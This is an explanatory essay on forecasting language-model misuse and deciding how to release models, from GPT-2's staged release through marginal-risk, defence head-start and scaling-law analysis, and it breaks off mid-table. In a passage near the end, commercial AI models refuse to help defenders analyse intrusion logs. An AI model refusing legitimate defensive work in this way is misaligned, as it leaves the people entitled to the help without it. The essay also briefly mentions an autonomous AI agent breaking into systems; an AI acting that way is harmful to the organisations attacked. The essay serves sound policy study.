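# Forecasting the growth of language-model capabilities and misuse, and what it implies for release policy

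## How GPT-2 raised the question, and the terms needed to discuss it

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. It generates text by repeatedly picking one of these words and adding it to the end. Companies that build language models must decide whether to publish each new one and in what form. That decision depends partly on forecasts of how capable the model and its successors will be, how much they will help people who want to do harm, and how soon somebody else will have the same thing anyway. The question became public in February 2019, when OpenAI, then a fairly obscure research lab, announced a language model named GPT-2 and held back the full version for fear that people might misuse it.

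### Parameters, compute and benchmarks

A language model contains a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns the words it receives into probabilities for the next word. Training starts with roughly random parameters. The model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and a standard procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word slightly more likely. Training repeats this an enormous number of times. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it learned from 40 gigabytes of text on 8 million web pages, which the company collected by following links on the forum Reddit that had earned at least three points from users. A developer can also train a finished model further on a narrower body of text, which is called fine-tuning. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews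 and could then generate fake reviews for a chosen star rating and product category.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Published estimates for GPT-2 disagree, but dynomight, in *GPT-2*, settles on roughly 10²¹ operations, which the world's fastest supercomputer of 2004 to 2008 could have performed in a few weeks. Forecasters care about compute because developers can buy more of it. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data. Researchers later fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate such inputs to a model's performance.

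A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which people score models. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun in a tricky sentence refers to, GPT-2 got 70.7% right; the previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it got 63.2% against a record of 59.2%. OpenAI also gave LAMBADA results as perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. GPT-2's figure was 8.6, meaning that it was on average about as unsure as someone choosing among 8.6 equally likely words. The old record was 99. (The logarithm of perplexity is the "loss" that developers watch during training.)

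These were good results for a model that had not been trained on the tasks, and they made GPT-2 a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. But nobody could tell from them how useful the model would be to a propagandist. OpenAI had to judge that mostly from samples of the model's writing. About half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable. It did poorly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

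In this debate, misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm. It includes disinformation, fraud, hacking and help with making weapons, but not accidents or the biases a model picks up from its training text. In 2019, worries about misuse were almost entirely about disinformation and fraud.

### The forms of release, and which of them a developer can undo

A developer can keep a model unreleased and use it only in-house. It can also give a few vetted outsiders access, which is now often called trusted access. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that eleven named partners and about forty other organisations got it for defensive work. A developer can also run the model on its own computers as a hosted service. The public reaches it through a web page or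 through an API, which lets other people's programs send text and get replies. Or the developer can release the model with open weights, which means publishing its parameters, also called weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

These options differ most in whether the developer can reverse its decision. The operator of a hosted service can filter it, cut off a customer or shut it down. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* recounts how Anthropic pulled the release of a model called Fable in 2026 in response to the US government. Trusted access is just as easy to end if the partners reach the model over a network, but if they hold their own copies, the developer can rely only on a contract. A release of open weights can't be reversed, because nobody can recall the copies or stop their holders from training away the safeguards.

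However, keeping a model's weights secret does not keep the idea secret. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point in *Import AI 377* about a voice-cloning system that Microsoft described in 2024 but did not release. He wrote that a technology sometimes starts to spread more because its makers have shown it can be done than because they distribute it.

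In 2019, "staged release" meant publishing smaller, weaker versions of a model first and the full one later. The term has since become vaguer. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Staged release*, now that most leading models reach the public only through an API, it generally means starting with narrow access and using that period to find and fix problems.

### What OpenAI predicted and what it withheld

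The February announcement listed good uses that OpenAI could foresee, among them writing assistants and better dialogue agents, and then four bad ones:

- generating misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, the messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

OpenAI published a research paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. Its announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people retelling the story usually attribute to the company. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first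 and to give the field time for a discussion.

The announcement gave no dates for the four misuses. Clark's interview for MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) contains about the closest thing to a testable forecast in the episode. Clark said that if the technology matured, people could use it for disinformation or propaganda, and added, "I'd give it one or two years".

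Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, recalls that many researchers thought OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was overblown, and that some called it a publicity stunt. An open letter asked OpenAI to publish the model. In reply, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

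The most useful objection came from Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, who told MIT Technology Review, "You don't need AI to create fake news." This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. OpenAI replied that troll farms had to pay their writers, and a program that wrote passable text for almost nothing might change how much fake news there was. Neither side had measured anything. Settling the question would have required comparing what a propagandist got done with and without GPT-2, and nobody ran that comparison in 2019.

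### Nine months of staged release

In May OpenAI replaced its one-off refusal with a plan to publish the model family in steps, sharing the larger versions with selected partners in the meantime and reviewing the evidence before each step. The factors it weighed included how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how soon others would publish something similar, and what OpenAI could learn or infer about misuse.

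| Version | Released in 2019 | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | February | Concern about deceptive or abusive text at scale from the full model |
| 355 million | May | Many others could already train a model this good |
| 774 million | August | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 1.5 billion | November | No strong evidence of misuse; others had released larger models |

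(OpenAI first labelled the three smaller versions 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected the figures.)

The data from this episode came from the partner studies. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news stories by GPT-2 and real ones from the *New York Times*. OpenAI reported in August that in one group 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real articles. A person had picked the GPT-2 samples from a larger batch, to imitate how a disinformation outfit would work, so the 72% reflects a human editor working with the model rather than the model alone.

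A second Cornell survey compared text from different sizes of GPT-2. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small gain between the last two as a reason to release the full model in November. That was a fair use of the score, but the score measures only how credible the finished text seems. It doesn't measure how many drafts the operator had to discard first, which matters at least as much if GPT-2 appealed to propagandists because it was cheap.

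Readers can also find generated text credible without being persuaded by it. Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, found in three experiments that people were largely unable to tell machine-written stories from human ones, but that reading the machine-written stories did little to change their views on policy. (Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI.) Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, written for a general audience, adds that readers often noticed mistakes in the text but still judged the stories authentic.

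Researchers on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing and generated synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that an extremist group with some technical skill could do the same, but not whether any group wanted to.

OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full GPT-2 model about 95% of the time, but OpenAI put the accuracy that a working system would need at 99.9% or better. If a platform screened a million genuine posts with a detector that erred on 5% of them, it would wrongly flag 50,000 as machine-written. Larger models' text was harder to detect. With a simple word-frequency classifier, accuracy fell from 88% on the smallest model's text to 74% on the largest's, according to OpenAI's closing report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts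 of Language Models* (2019). Fine-tuning the language model lowered accuracy further.

By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The closing report describes this as "minimal evidence of misuse". The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that the full model was safe, because OpenAI had released that model only that month, and other groups' public copies of similar size had existed only since August. Detectors were 95% accurate, so a modest campaign could also have gone unnoticed. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

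### The groups that built their own

By August OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Some of them also limited what they released. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, a similar model specialised in news, and at first withheld the large versions. The Israeli startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter variant of its text generator, HAIM. Two graduate students at Brown University, however, replicated the full model in August and put their copy, OpenGPT-2, online for anyone to use. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a commentary from the time, noted that neither had a background in language modelling. Salesforce also released a comparable model, CTRL. By then the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding.

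In August 2019, OpenAI judged that coordination between labs was "difficult, but possible", and the behaviour of GROVER's and HAIM's makers gives that some support. Clark later came to suspect that withholding GPT-2 had the opposite effect, arguing in a June 2024 essay that it broke a norm of openness and so provoked people into building and publishing their own versions, and that a plain release would have led to fewer copies. Nobody can test this claim, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model at the start. It still deserves some weight, because Clark helped run the policy and had reason to defend it.

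Falling costs would have ended the wait anyway. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, calculated that the original training run used 32 of Google's specialised chips for a week and cost about $43,000. By January 2026 Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 evaluations with a three-hour run costing about $73, in figures that Willison (2026) reproduces. That is a 600-fold drop in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Clark's rougher estimate in 2024 was a fall from $100,000 to $500, and Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets a hundred times cheaper in half a decade.

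### How the predictions turned out

*Release Strategies* also named four trends to watch beyond GPT-2: language models would move onto phones and other personal devices, users would gain finer control over the output, developers would do more analysis of risks, and better tools would let less skilled people, including attackers, use the models. It expected public APIs for text generation as well, and machine-written text that would be harder to detect as models grew.

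The API came first, in June 2020, when OpenAI itself opened one for GPT-3, seven months after the report. Finer control and ease of use came in 2022, when OpenAI trained models to follow plain instructions and then, in November, released one with a chat interface as ChatGPT. Phones with a built-in language model were on sale by the end of 2023. The forecast about detection also proved accurate. In January 2023 OpenAI published a new detector that caught 26% of AI-written text, and six months later it withdrew the tool for low accuracy. Risk analysis grew too, as the large developers made it normal practice to run safety tests and publish safety reports before a launch.

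The report got the direction of every prediction right. This is less impressive as forecasting than it sounds, because none of the predictions included a date or a probability, and the prediction of "more risk analysis" would have been hard to get wrong.

The four misuses from February are a better test. Clark judged in 2024 that all of them had happened, but mostly with much better systems, much later than expected and with milder effects. One documented case is a Russian propaganda site that began using AI to write its articles in 2023. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, the range of topics the site covered nearly doubled, and 880 American adults in a survey experiment found the AI-era articles no less credible than the earlier ones. This is very close to what OpenAI had described, but it happened more than two years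 after the end of Clark's window of "one or two years".

Clark attributes the delay to the team having asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, when very few organisations have that much skill and money. Ordinary abusers waited until there was an interface they could type into. The team also failed to forecast the use that Clark thinks has probably been the most disruptive, which is mass-producing low-grade web content to earn money. They were looking for malicious actors, and this use doesn't require any.

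### Was the alarm misplaced, or early?

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, cites GPT-2 as a case of "outsized caution" relative to a system's apparent power. It attributes the mistake to the company's belief that artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people at every mental task, would arrive in one sudden jump, so that the only way to prepare was to rehearse on harmless models. OpenAI has since dropped that belief.

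Brundage, who had been closely involved in the 2019 decision and had since left the company, objected publicly. Nolan reports that Brundage wrote that the caution had nothing to do with sudden jumps. OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned at each step, an approach it now recommends and calls iterative deployment. Brundage's larger complaint was about the burden of proof. If the lesson of GPT-2 is that warnings are alarmist until somebody produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, then the default becomes "just keep shipping". In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related point that people who remember only that OpenAI "looked silly", without knowing why the decision was a mistake, will draw the wrong lesson from it.

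The critics were right that GPT-2 itself was not dangerous. The full model has been free to download since November 2019, which is a far better test than nine months of watching internet forums, and Clark, who had every reason to cite harm from it, cites later systems instead. But OpenAI was right that models of this kind would end up writing propaganda and phishing emails. Whether the delay was a mistake depends on how much harm it did. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at NVIDIA whom The Decoder quotes, thought in 2019 that a staged release did little good for a model so easy to replicate but might set a useful precedent. The backlash, if Clark is right about it, weighs against that possible benefit.

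Clark's own conclusion is the most specific of these and concerns forecasting. People who understand a technology can often predict what others will eventually do with it, but they have a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of misuse, which a decision to withhold a model depends on. Clark also regrets how little evidence supported the list of misuses. OpenAI had a study comparing fake news with real news, which helped to support the argument, but it had no experiment to support "impersonate others online". When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview seven years later, it could point to thousands of serious software flaws that the model had already found.

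## What a release decision needs from a forecast

OpenAI's 2019 list of misuses came roughly true, but it gave the company little help in deciding how long to hold GPT-2 back, because it contained no amounts and no dates. A developer in that position needs estimates of five things:

- the harm that the release would add
- the benefit that people would go without in the meantime
- the time until somebody else releases an equally capable model
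- the time until defences against the misuse are ready
- whether the developer could undo the release

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights today. Criminals would then use the model to do 30 units of harm a month until month 9, when defenders finish their protections and the harm stops. Everyone else would get 20 units of benefit a month. A rival will publish an equally good model in month 6, and from then on nobody gains or loses by what the first developer does. (The units could be dollars or anything else, provided that harm and benefit use the same ones.)

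If the developer publishes today, criminals do 9 × 30 = 270 units of harm. If it waits six months, they have only the three months between the rival's release and the defences, and do 3 × 30 = 90 units. Waiting avoids 180 units of harm, but the public loses 6 × 20 = 120 units of benefit, so the net gain is 60. If the harm were only 10 units a month, waiting would avoid 60 units of harm and still forgo 120 units of benefit, for a net loss of 60.

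The developer could also immediately give the model only to the people who build defences. Suppose this gets the defences ready by month 5, when the developer publishes the model. Defences are then in place before criminals get the model, so the plan avoids all 270 units of harm. The public loses five months of benefit, or 100 units, so the net gain is 170 units. Defenders would also get the model under an open release, so the plan assumes that they work faster with an organised head start than when everyone starts at once and they are under attack. This may not hold in a real programme.

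The table gives the gain from each plan, compared with publishing today, when one part of the forecast turns out to be wrong.

| What turns out to be true | Hold for six months | Defenders first, then publish |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast was right | +60 | +170 |
| Harm is 10 a month, not 30 | −60 | −10 |
| Benefit is 35 a month, not 20 | −30 | +95 |
| The rival publishes in month 3 | +30 | +150 |
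| Criminals steal an equal model in month 3; everyone else waits until month 6 | −30 | +110 |
| Without the model, defenders need until month 12 | −30 | +170 |

Whether a plain six-month hold is worthwhile depends mainly on whether monthly harm exceeds monthly benefit. The rival's release date affects how much the hold helps or hurts, but not which it does, as long as criminals and the public get the rival's model at the same time. The hold does more harm than good if criminals get a substitute before month 4 and the public doesn't, or if keeping the model from defenders delays the defences past month 11. Giving defenders the model first is still worthwhile under most of these errors, but not if the forecast overestimates the harm threefold, and nobody had measured that harm in 2019.

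### The harm a release adds

The 30 units a month are the release's marginal risk, the extra harm that Socher doubted in the case of GPT-2. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Name the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
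3. Find out what already protects people against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with closed models and older tools such as web search.
5. Work out how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. None of the six shows by itself that open models have made things worse, though their findings may still be correct.

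They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software security flaws, since attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for years. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but once somebody has fine-tuned an open image model for the purpose, people with no skill can make them on a laptop.

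The February 2024 verdict on software flaws rested on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Two years later, Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding such flaws. An estimate of marginal risk therefore needs a date and has to be redone as models improve.

Developers can also go wrong by comparing each new model only with what is already public. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the existing risk, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the total rises by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and proposes fixing a tolerable level of risk before measuring additions to it. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the danger is worst with open weights, because a release based on a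 mistaken comparison can't be undone. Developers and regulators need the marginal figure to see how much a single decision changes the risk, and the running total to see how much the risk has changed since they started counting.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Publication also helps people trying to prevent misuse, so the net harm depends on whether they or the misusers gain more from it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examined this question after the dispute over GPT-2.

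A publication helps an attacker only if they can apply the knowledge in it and couldn't have got that knowledge another way. A state agency with first-rate researchers may be able to get it anyway, and an unskilled amateur may be unable to apply it. The attackers who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. This zone depends on what the developer publishes. A research paper mostly helps people who could nearly have done the research themselves, while trained weights help people who couldn't afford the training.

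Defenders need to be able to use the knowledge too, and they need a fix that can reach everyone at a bearable cost. Software flaws largely meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, it closes the hole completely, and computers install it automatically. This is why security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, after giving the software maker time to respond.

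Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a real fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Since AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, they tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately left out the benefits of publication other than security, so their conclusion is only one input to a release decision.

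The worries of 2026 are more about hacking than those of 2020 were. This ought to strengthen the case for publication, since software flaws can be patched, but patching has become slower relative to attacks. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) reports that attackers can now turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours, while the software sector takes an average of about 63 days to fix a known flaw.

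### The benefit forgone, and narrower tools than withholding

Withholding a model stops its good uses as well as its bad ones. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff" and express it as a product of two ratios:

- The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use.
- The targetedness ratio is the percentage of the harm that a restriction prevents, divided by the percentage of the benefit that it destroys.

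If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys. Complete withholding has a targetedness ratio of 1 because it stops all uses, harmful and beneficial, so the product in the worked example is 30/20, or 1.5. If harm is 10 a month instead, the product falls to 0.5.

Suppose instead that the developer hosts the model behind a filter that stops 60% of the misuse and 5% of the legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is 12. Even with harm at 10 a month, the product is 6, so the filter is worth having even though withholding the model is not.

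Whether such a filter exists depends on the misuse. A phishing email tailored to one victim looks much like a marketing email, so a filter that catches phishing will also catch a lot of marketing. Toxic chemicals are easier to filter out. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who in 2021 reversed the toxicity penalty in a drug-design program and got a list of over 40,000 toxins within hours, on a 2015 MacBook. A hosted version of the program could refuse to output anything above a set toxicity, and an approval process could give access to the few scientists who need such compounds.

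Anderljung and Hazell would restrict access to a capability when the harm is large, the restriction spares most legitimate use, and later measures such as policing or spam filtering aren't enough. They admit that restricting access is usually blunter than those later measures, because the developer knows less about what a user intends than the police know after a crime. Some of the lost benefit is also indirect. For example, if academics can't use a model, everyone learns less about its faults.

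### The time until others catch up

Training a computer to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to distinguish two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. Under the "access effect", a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Under the "performance effect", a given budget buys a better model, so the richest developers also advance.

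Efficiency gains thus help create new capabilities and spread existing ones. The biggest spenders will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and for a while only they will have it. For each capability, a forecaster needs to estimate when the leader will reach it and when a group with perhaps a hundredth of the leader's budget will. The gap between these dates shrinks if performance hits a ceiling, and the leader can end it at any time by publishing its model's weights.

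The rival's publication date is partly a choice, though. In the worked example, a developer that holds back alone gains 60 units. If the rival also held back until month 9, the two together would avoid 270 units of harm and give up 180 units of benefit, for a net gain of 90. But if each expects the other to publish next month, each expects to gain only 10 by holding back, and a little commercial pressure would make both publish.

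Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore the argument that "somebody else will publish it anyway" and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice if rivals would follow the developer's example, but poor advice if a rival will publish regardless, because holding back protects nobody once the rival has published. So a forecast of catch-up has to cover how rivals would react to the developer's choice as well as how fast they are improving.

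### The time until defences are ready

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) calls the gap between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Preparing need not involve AI. A country might screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or help power companies rework their security.

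Toner's argument depends on the difference between policies that target the frontier and policies that target a fixed capability. Building the best model at any moment takes enormous amounts of computing, so a government can track who is doing it. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed capability, and the computing needed to reproduce it keeps falling until a gaming computer is enough. Keeping that ability from everyone would require controls that grew more invasive and less effective over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

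Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's wide availability, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting that availability earlier. In the worked example, the buffer is six months and the defences take nine. A forecast that let defenders start three months earlier would prevent 90 units of harm without reducing the benefit to the public, whether or not the developer held the model back. This assumes that defenders would act on a forecast, which is harder than acting on a demonstration. Toner also warns that the buffer may prove too short if AI advances very quickly, and that the argument doesn't cover the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

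Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only the people who can't get a substitute, and models the delay separately for each group. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model today adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at that point, where q is how useful the model is to the group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, the release would have added 0.39 of the model's usefulness to the attackers and 0.50 to the defenders. For petty criminals with no other source, it would have added nearly all of it. A release can therefore narrow the gap between sophisticated attackers and defenders while also helping many amateur attackers.

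A head start helps only if defenders deploy protection before attackers find one of these substitutes. Suppose defenders deploy protection at a rate of 0.5 a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, and the developer gives defenders a one-year head start. Protection arrives first only 11% of the time, and an unlimited head start would raise this only to about 11.1%. The length of a head start therefore shows very little about whether it will work.

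Landolt and colleagues are more optimistic. They modelled a race between a defender patching flaws and an attacker exploiting them, with AI helping both. When both sides got each new model at the same time, attacks became more frequent and the defender was barely better off. Giving the defender the model first beat both public release and a complete embargo in 80 to 95% of the simulations, depending on the model. In Commey's simulations, early access followed by publication was the best option in only 31% of cases, while immediate release of weights with safeguards was best in 44%.

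Much of this difference comes from the assumptions. Landolt and colleagues assume that the attacker stays a generation behind for the whole head start, so nobody steals the model and no rival publishes one. Commey allows for substitutes and also counts benefits outside security. Neither simulation uses measured values for the quantities that matter most. Landolt and colleagues had an AI model play a panel of five experts and estimate how much each model helps each side, and Commey's percentages change a great deal with the range of values tested. The simulations are most useful for identifying what to find out. Commey lists such unknowns, including how long each group needs to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers only a public release would enable.

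### Why an irreversible release makes waiting worth something

The developer in the example knows all its numbers. Suppose instead that it thinks harms of 30 and 10 a month are equally likely. The average is 20, the same as the benefit, so publishing today and holding for six months look equally good.

But suppose one month of testing would reveal the true harm. The developer can wait a month, then publish if the harm is 10 and keep holding if it is 30. If the harm is 10, publication brings a net 10 units a month for the five months until the rival's release, or 50 units. If the harm is 30, the developer does no worse than if it had planned to hold all along. The plan is worth 25 units on average, all because the developer can act on the test result. A developer that has already published its weights can't do that, but one that runs a hosted service can launch today and shut the model down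 if the harm turns out to be 30.

Economists call this a real option. According to the summary of the theory in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a firm should generally require more than a positive expected value before making an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff. The option has value only if there will be a real decision to make later. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy and finds that society should adopt a technology gradually if it learns about the technology's misuse over time.

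Gans (2024) points out in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if harms show up only when people use a technology, waiting reveals nothing about them. With a benefit of 1, possible damage of 3, and a second period that counts 90% as much as the first, adoption without any learning is worthwhile if the chance of damage is below 33%. If use reveals the damage and society can reverse course, Gans's payoff formula makes full adoption worthwhile up to a chance of about 49%. If society can't reverse course, full adoption is best only up to about 21%.

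Gans's argument therefore supports quick release in forms that a developer can withdraw, but it supports releasing open weights much less strongly. A few months of hosted use would give the developer some of the evidence Gans wants while it can still reverse the release. Hosted use wouldn't show what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so the developer has to test that itself.

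### The case for openness, and how far it answers the case for waiting

Kapoor and colleagues describe several benefits of open weights. Outside researchers can examine a model directly and repeat each other's experiments. Hospitals and banks can run it without sending private data to anyone. Programmers can adapt it to languages that its developer ignored, and people other than the developer can decide what it should refuse to do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that open weights spread the ability to build and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and companies.

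These benefits have limits. Studying how a model picked up its biases requires the training data, which developers rarely publish along with the weights. Large models are also hard to run. Commey notes that the Chinese company Moonshot published its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended at least 64 specialised chips to run it, which no small hospital has.

The objection about power partly concerns the developers. A company that withholds a model can still use it, sell access to it and choose its partners. Commey observes that the income from selling access continues whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer, so a company's preference for withholding is poor evidence that withholding serves the public. A company can be just as selfish in preferring to publish, if free weights undercut a competitor and the misuse harms other people.

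Handing release decisions to governments transfers the problem to them without solving it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argue that a serious attempt to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would require licences for open models and even hosted ones. They ask supporters of such intervention how far they would go. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. A commentary in Lawfare adds that an approval process with unclear standards may reward good relations with the government more than safety, and that controlling releases does not address models that companies use internally.

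This objection is stronger the longer the restriction lasts. Toner rejects indefinite control but values the existing lag of months or years before open models match the best private ones. A six-month delay with a public end date gives a company or an official far less power than a permanent licensing system. But someone still chooses who gets the model first, and that choice needs outside scrutiny.

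A recent incident supports the complaint that withholding slows defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commey recounts that the models refused because the logs contained real attack commands, and the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model they ran themselves. The incident shows that a safeguard can hinder the people it is supposed to protect, though one case can't establish how often this happens.

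Early access addresses this only for the defenders who get it. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among today's poorly defended systems, and a programme for a few dozen technology companies won't reach most of them directly. Commey suggests that organisations responding to emergencies keep a vetted model on their own computers, which they could do without anyone publishing it. Safety researchers could get weights under similar terms, although a developer that chooses its own examiners may not choose the harshest ones.

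The argument for waiting can also be abused. There is always more to learn, so a developer or regulator could give the same reason for delay every month and never be proved wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably want stronger justification for a restriction when the harm is only anticipated and less restrictive measures are available. Under the option argument, waiting has value only if it will produce information that could change the decision. A developer that holds a model back should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn, by what date, and which result would make it publish. Commey would also have the developer list the events that would reopen the question early, such as a rival's release or defenders failing to deploy what they promised.

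Under a rule that forbids action until harm has occurred, action on open weights would come too late. Tse and colleagues recommend that open-weight developers set lower danger limits than they would for a hosted model and consider limited forms of access before publishing the weights. One of the two organisations these researchers represent develops open models itself.

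## Predictions from scaling laws and training loss

Developers can forecast a language model's loss very accurately before they train it. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it did not see in training. The forecast helps in planning a training run, but a developer deciding on a release wants to know, for example, whether the model will help someone write working malware, which loss does not directly measure. Researchers have spent several years trying to predict such capabilities from loss, with mixed results.

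### How to calculate loss

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss is calculated. The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. If that probability is 25%, the loss on the token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, or 1.39. At 50% the loss would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero. The model's loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens. Researchers also call this average log-perplexity, because raising e to this power gives the perplexity.

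The loss is an average that counts every token equally. Many tokens in a computer program are brackets, spaces and repeated names, so a model can get much better at the few tokens that require reasoning while the average barely changes. The loss also depends on the test text. The same model might have a loss of 0.9 on program code and 1.9 on web pages, because code is more repetitive.

### The power laws

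Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models at OpenAI, the largest about the size of GPT-2. The models' losses followed power laws, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. As long as neither model size nor data limited performance, ten times the training compute cut the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends held as the input grew more than ten-million-fold.

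A law of this form can't hold forever, because it would eventually take the loss to zero, and nobody could predict every word of a text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at the AI lab DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore included a floor. They trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss per token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
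- E = 1.69 is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.
- A = 406.4 and a = 0.34 set the penalty for having too few parameters.
- B = 410.7 and b = 0.28 set the penalty for having too little data.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should increase N and D at about the same rate. Ten times the compute would then allow about 3.16 (the square root of ten) times as many parameters and tokens. The table applies the formula to their model, Chinchilla, and to two larger models with the same ratio of tokens to parameters.

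| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
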